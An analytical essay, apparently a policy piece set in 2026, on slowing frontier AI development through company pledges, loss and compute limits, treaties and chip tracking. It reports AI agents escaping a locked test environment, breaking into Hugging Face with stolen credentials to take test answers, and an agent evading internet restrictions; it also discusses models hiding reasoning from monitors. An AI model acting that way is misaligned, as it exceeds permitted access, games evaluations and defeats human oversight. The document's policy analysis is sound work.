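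A young field has the advantage that its members haven't yet invested heavily, which a costly field lacks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Nobody had that much to lose from a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974. Berg's worry about companies dominating a field applies here, even though there are very few companies.

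On the other hand, researchers in an older field know more about its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

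This view is convenient for him, since his company kept building in the meantime. But if he is right, frontier AI has reached the middle period in Collingridge's dilemma, when there is enough evidence to justify restraint and still few enough people to agree on it.

### July: employees ask for a brake

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the agents found an unknown security flaw and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given.

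A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for pacing "automated AI development".

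The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but they did not ask any company to slow down, and they set no limit or date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The new statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next. They included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. These signatures corrected the main weakness of the 2023 letter, which hardly anyone in charge of a frontier model had signed. But the new statement asked for much less, and nobody could breach it, just as nobody could clearly breach the principles AI researchers adopted in 2017.

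The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They mostly feared being the only ones to slow down, which fits Carlsmith's stag hunt as well as the classic prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, so Axios may be too pessimistic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped to "establish common knowledge" that laboratories might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, that kind of assurance could be enough to get them to do so.

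### Two companies slow down separately

OpenAI did slow down, at least for a while. Altman said in late July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to pause training. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By then there had been more incidents, including one in which an agent got around its internet restrictions and caused a leak of users' images.

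These reports may describe one long pause or several short ones. Either way, OpenAI kept releasing models and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks and said no incident had prompted the delay.

So a company can slow down alone, despite what the signatories said about competitive pressure. But these delays were short, each company chose its own, and outsiders could do little to check them. A leading laboratory's willingness to give up some weeks of progress doesn't show that it would give up its lead.

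Amodei's September essay proposed something more lasting, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

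Amodei promised only the first step, which Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did, and by November the company had begun working with such evaluators. This resembles the way bank supervisors sit among a bank's own staff. A similar arrangement would have helped Joliot in 1939, when he could not tell whether the Americans were really holding back their papers.

Rival leaders Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call for a slowdown, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). At a staff meeting that month, Altman had also raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Several laboratories agreed that autumn, under an accord with the White House, to establish standards and best practices for safety, but neither the accord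 nor these statements committed anyone to a particular limit.

### November: proposals for actual limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested how to measure one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results.

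*Pretraining loss* measures performance in the first stage, and lower is better. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln q. The overall loss is the average over many tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of k is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A loss in that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

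This is much closer to the 1974 appeal than the July statement was, because it names the work to hold back and a condition for resuming it. But Pachocki left the first limit to an industry standard. He did make one sacrifice by publishing OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5, which showed competitors where the company stood.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing. The speed limits are meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people in control. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

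Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to put safeguards in place before each increase. They would raise the limit as confidence in safety methods grew. 凤凰网 notes that the proposal contains few details and gives government no role.

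### Can prediction error set a speed limit?

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out.

The first is that pretraining loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for general capability:

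| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own data support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from other improvements. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.2.

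In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those models, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the methods it didn't cover.

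Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing their training in a way that worsened the measured loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

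Even honest companies would need a common scale for loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a model gives a word a probability of one in four and the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the word is two tokens, each with a probability of one half, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the model predicted the word equally well. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily produce such a set.

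The third objection is about safety. A limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

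Larsen and colleagues add that under almost any slowdown, companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. The longer this went on, the more a company could gain by breaking the agreement, and the more a thief could gain by stealing the methods. In the survival formula, the breach rate would rise with time even if no new companies arrived. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in pretraining methods too. Still, they favour Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because even a flawed standard would gain some time and companies could improve it.

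The two chief scientists disagree about how to measure progress, but both accept that laboratories may need shared limits. Szilard never persuaded Joliot of that. Each company's actions have been more modest.

| 2026 | Request to others | Promise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | US support for tools to pace AI | None | None |
| OpenAI, July to September | Possible joint pause | None | Paused some frontier training |
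| Amodei, September | Agreements between companies, then between governments | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Work with evaluators began by November |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Common limits on loss and other measures | None by OpenAI alone | Published OpenAI's losses |
| Amodei, end of November | Legislation with five elements | To formalise Anthropic's first steps | Delayed pretraining by six weeks |
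| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Agreed limits that rise with safety | None | None beyond the earlier pauses |
| Kaplan, 4 December | Broader measures than loss | None | Published Anthropic's losses |

### A ban above a fixed scale

Scher and colleagues would go much further than any of the companies. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

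If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly quickly but would struggle to break the ban.

The limit is also low enough that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, had already exceeded it. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

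The treaty would also restrict research, since better methods would otherwise make models more capable within the limit. Researchers can test many ideas on a handful of chips, which would be harder for inspectors to find than thousands, so the number of people doing the research matters. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and permanent inspectors like those at every American nuclear power station. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If tens of thousands of people do such work now, that might still leave hundreds or thousands.

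Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing benefits, giving up America's lead and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. Their proposal is most useful for showing what lasting restraint might require, and the companies' proposals fall far short of that.

### Would a slowdown mainly protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the companies want to shape regulation to protect their own position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. A firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. A common limit would also stop competitors from overtaking whoever was ahead when it took effect.

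The companies clearly have such interests, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. OpenAI hurt itself by pausing and by publishing its losses, which would be odd if it wanted only to look responsible. Rules could also exempt small firms by applying only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue. A better test of the companies' motives would be whether they accept stricter limits than their rivals face, which none has yet had to do.

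Competition law is a separate obstacle, which neither the physicists of 1939 nor the biologists of 1974 faced. Governments generally forbid rival firms to agree to limit output or delay better products, because such deals hurt customers. An agreement among AI companies to postpone stronger models could look much the same. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. This gives the companies a good reason to ask for legislation, since a limit imposed by law is not a private deal. It also gives them a respectable excuse for waiting, although each can slow down on its own without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

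Some companies would also stay outside any American arrangement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough guesses from 2025 suggest that adding a single country could make the delay several times longer, which is possible only because so few countries are near the frontier.

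Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China about safety. These aims partly conflict. Export controls make the field harder to enter, but they are also a sign to China that the United States wants to stay ahead, which makes a promise to slow down together harder to believe. Scher and colleagues would address this mistrust by letting each side independently verify the other's compliance.

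The two governments are talking, but neither has announced a limit on training. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could build some trust. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

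### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a person or a second AI system check it for signs of deception or sabotage. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this ability. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out the bad parts. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the written reasoning drift from ordinary language. New designs may let models reason in internal numbers that nobody can read.

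Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers to create standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They did not ask for a ban on any method. The roughly 40 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, and included Pachocki. As with the recombinant DNA letter, some of the people making the request would have to hold back themselves.

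Companies also have more incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable than to limit training. A company that keeps it readable can catch its models' faults whether or not its rivals do the same, so one company's breach doesn't undo the others' restraint. Companies will be tempted to give up readable reasoning if unreadable reasoning turns out to be much cheaper or more capable.

Developers have complied in part. OpenAI published a set of tests in December 2025, but the industry has not agreed on shared rules. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki was still urging developers in November 2026 to set common norms for evaluating their most advanced models. He also expected the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and said developers might have to reach certain milestones before going further, such as finding a successor to monitoring written reasoning.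 Companies rarely announce the designs they reject, so it is hard to tell whether any of them has given up a more capable design to keep its models' reasoning readable.

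## How long could a window at the AI frontier last?

About ten companies train frontier models today, but their number will stay small only while the work stays hard. The work is getting easier because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, many of which they can develop on a handful of chips. Rival developers also copy a new kind of model once they know it works, and AI systems do a growing share of the research. According to published estimates, better methods alone could make it possible in one to four years to use a small hidden cluster to train a model that needs a large data centre today.

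### A hundred times less computation

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed for a given level of AI capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train with today's methods. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly what 16 H100 chips could do in two years. Better methods would have to cut the computation a hundredfold to bring the model under that limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years is:

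**t = ln 100 / ln r**

The last column of the table gives the time until a single H100, running for a year, could train the same model.

| Yearly reduction | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Long before that, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller clusters.

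These figures apply to a fixed level of capability. By the time a hidden cluster could train a model as good as today's best, the leading companies would have a better one, unless an agreement had stopped them. The calculation therefore matters most if models at today's level are already dangerous, or nearly so. If the danger begins with models that need ten times as much computation, the window lasts another 1.3 years at the middle rate.

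Even the slowest estimate may overstate the progress available to an outsider. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Better data had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes more than seven years.

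Frontier companies have surely improved faster. Patel and Han used only public methods, studied only pretraining, and stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ run. But someone with a hidden cluster might also have only public methods. In that case, how quickly they catch up depends on how much the leading companies publish or lose to theft.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

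In his December article on pacing, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models had used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶, since Kaplan had said only "most".

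The disclosure shortens the window in the example because it lowers the starting point. If a frontier model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10²⁴ will be enough after 1.7 years at the middle rate, rather than 2.6. backslashN thought this was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might be dangerous soon, or already.

That worry is justified for high limits. The 2023 American rule required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of these models. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower and would still cover a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, though that is only 20 times the limit. Given the disclosure, such a cautious limit looks sensible.

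It also changes our understanding of what keeps newcomers out. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to around 20 million H100s, so the run would use about 0.05% of it. OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Far more than ten organisations must therefore own or rent enough chips for a run of this size.

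The final training run isn't the main expense either. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $56 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that went to serving customers, but companies also use a lot of computation on experiments to see which training recipes work best, as You describes in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. According to the same article, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that it lacked the other companies' improved methods.

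Knowledge is therefore a large part of the entry barrier. A newcomer has to pay for thousands of experiments, most of which fail, unless someone else reveals the results. A leaked recipe could remove that part of the barrier very quickly, but the newcomer would still have to buy or rent any chips it lacked.

### What eight chips can do

Some of the experiments are cheap. Scher cites Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in a day and a half and would cost about $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

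A pact among ten companies therefore cannot hold back new ideas, but an idea is useful only to a developer who knows it works at full scale. Practitioners say many methods that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations help more as training runs grow. The count of innovations that needed few chips also leaves out the ideas that failed and the large experiments companies ran to tell good ideas from bad. Even by this count, half of the innovations needed more than eight chips.

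Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the point with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Someone limited to small runs would hardly notice the benefit.

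The same effect could make the one-to-four-year estimate too short. If companies measure their progress on very large runs, part of the gain will disappear when someone uses the same methods with a hundredth of the computation. Davidson thinks the effect barely distorts companies' own measurements, because they probably take them every few months and their runs hardly grow in that time. The difference in scale is much larger for a rogue developer using 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶. Nobody has published data showing how much of the gain would remain.

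For now, many groups can invent methods, but few organisations can test them properly. Small groups mostly supply the frontier with ideas rather than joining it.

### How fast followers catch up

Once a developer shows that a new kind of model works, others can try to match it. The history of GPT-3 suggests how long that takes. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020. About a year later, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of similar size, built mainly for Chinese and Korean. Meta offered researchers its own version, OPT-175B, almost two years after OpenAI described GPT-3. In July 2022, an international group released BLOOM, which anyone could download.

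OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it hid the full reasoning from users and said little about the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek put a similar model online ten weeks later. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had trained the model.

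| Original | How much OpenAI published | First similar model | First one anyone could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Design, size and amount of computation | About 11 months | 26 months |
| o1, September 2024 | Little beyond the general approach | About 2 months | 4 months |

Followers copied the more secret model much faster, but the two tasks were too different for this to show that secrecy is useless. In 2020 hardly anyone had the chips, money or experience to train a model as large as GPT-3. By late 2024 DeepSeek already had a strong general model and needed only a relatively cheap extra stage of training. Like the fullerene chemists of 1991, it lacked only the founding result. When a subfield is this close to what others can already do, announcing that something is possible may give away most of the secret.

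Getting the full benefit of a new method can take longer than copying it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but only in late 2025. If reasoning training explains both changes, even a leading company like Anthropic needed about a year to match OpenAI's pace, although it had released its first reasoning model in February 2025.

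In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, so the gap seems not to have changed much. The gap is longer if one counts unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the companies have some that are more powerful than any the public can use.

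An open-weight release adds far more parties to an agreement than a new competitor does, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. If a released model proves dangerous, nobody can recall it. A gap of some months therefore gives governments very little time to discover a danger in the leading models and persuade slower developers not to release similar ones.

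Fixed limits on computation also cover more developers as chips get cheaper, even if the number of developers at the frontier doesn't grow. Epoch AI estimated that the first model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models within a few years. Some of the models in that count may fall below 10²⁶, given what Kaplan disclosed about public estimates.

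### When AI does the research

Every estimate of the field's size so far has counted people or organisations. That stops making sense if AI agents do the research, because a company can run a thousand copies of a good AI researcher as soon as it has one and the chips to run them.

The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings:

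- Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.
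- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

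People who accept that progress has sped up disagree about the cause. nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning training simply reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, which would leave less for AI researchers to explain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR's 80% leaves out the chips Anthropic added for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

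**speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45**

Labour here includes both people and AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling computation as well makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, so labour and computation tend to grow together. When Tadepalli counts the extra chips separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

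Others doubt that even complete automation of research tasks would transform the field. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in September that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, and to remain a bottleneck. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, likewise thinks that AI will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different. METR's assessment, which came after both pieces, is evidence that the pace has risen a good deal. The assessment doesn't refute the idea of a human bottleneck, because people were still doing the most important parts.

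Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it later. A doubling of speed rules out only the strongest versions of the view that a chip shortage would slow progress.

Even a modest speed-up could shorten a restraint window. If methods improved twice as fast, so that the computation needed fell 36-fold a year instead of 6-fold, the hundredfold reduction would take 1.3 years instead of 2.6. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capability, not efficiency.

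Automation could also make the field smaller in one respect. As long as only a few companies have the best automated researchers and the chips to run them, their lead over everyone else may grow. But secret projects would be easier to hide, since a government could run one with twenty people and many AI agents instead of recruiting well-known experts. On the other hand, Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

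If the weights of an AI that could do such research leaked, the number of potential researchers would depend only on the number of chips. An agreement that restricted human researchers would then not cover most of the field.

### Which changes can people undo?

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
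|---|---|---|
| Methods that need less computation | Too many existing chips to track | Tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips |
| New kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Too many makers of new chips | AI companies' political influence |
| Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small clusters | States' refusal to accept inspections |
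| Release or theft of such a model | Failure of restrictions on research | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of an AI that can keep itself running without people | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Changes in world politics, such as a war between the United States and China | |

The first column lists mostly things that people can copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted its dangerous model. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" also covers a model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one. A model good enough at AI research to do the most important parts of training would probably qualify, even if it could not harm anyone directly.

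A failure that the last column shows as reversible may still cause an irreversible one. In Barnett's analysis, states that refuse inspections or a trick that defeats chip monitoring can lead directly to a dangerous model. The states might change their minds a year later, after the model has been created.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the line between the first two columns is not sharp. Hidden chips eventually wear out, which partly undoes a mistake with hardware, while a published method remains public. However, better methods would make the surviving chips more useful every year.

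There is now some evidence for Barnett's warning that no clear signal will mark the last chance. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just said that it might cross the threshold imminently when Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded on 6 November that it already had. Four days later the company said that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

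There was similar doubt about the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If experts can say only that the threshold may have been crossed, and only four months later, it is not much use for deciding when to act. Even that uncertain finding, about one company, took 11 weeks of access.

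The experts were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Better tests might help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

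Regular figures from inside the companies would give more warning. Anthropic proposes, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It has published a first set of numbers, but it also dropped METR's planned check of how it split computation between capabilities and safety. A company's own figures will reassure its rivals only if somebody else can verify them.

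### What could keep the window open longer?

Chip manufacturing is the most durable part of the entry barrier. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so he thinks tracking new chips from the factory would be much easier than finding those already sold. Governments could help by restricting exports of chip-making equipment.

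Tracking new chips would cover a growing share of the world's computing power. If the total doubled every year, seven-eighths of it would be on tracked chips after three years. But the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. The equivalent of 20 million H100s is already in use, so a country or company that hid one chip in 2,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months.

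Barnett would also put a device in each new chip, and the chip would work only if the device reported its location. Small customers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, so they could still use AI and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. Nobody has yet shown that the location devices could withstand an attack by a determined state, which would have physical possession of the chips and years to work on them.

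Developers might get around inspections by training one model across many small clusters linked over the internet. Governments could cap the memory in unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for the training traffic. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods for this kind of training. An agreement not to publish such work would be narrow, and the companies would give up little by joining it, so it may be one of the easier forms of restraint still available.

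Secrecy about other methods also helps, and companies already have commercial reasons for it. It didn't delay DeepSeek for long in 2024, but a rival that has to rediscover many small improvements will take longer than one that needs a single idea. However, secrecy hides the danger as well as the methods. Anthropic removed METR's evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the removal also left governments and the public less able to judge how much time they have.

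Slowing the research itself could add the most time. Take Greenblatt's equation at face value, and start from the middle estimate of 2.6 years for the hundredfold reduction:

| Change in research | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Computation for experiments cut to a tenth | 7.2 |
| Research labour cut to a tenth | 9.1 |
| Both cut to a tenth | 26 |

Nobody has tested the equation with cuts this deep, so the later figures are very rough. A cut in labour has the larger effect only if governments can enforce it, which gets harder as AI takes over the work. Tadepalli favours limits on research computation, which still bind when the researchers are AI systems, because both the systems and their experiments run on chips. Inspectors could find the large clusters where companies test their ideas, but they would probably miss groups of eight chips. About half of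 the innovations were developed on groups that small, though few people with only eight chips could tell which innovations would work at full size.
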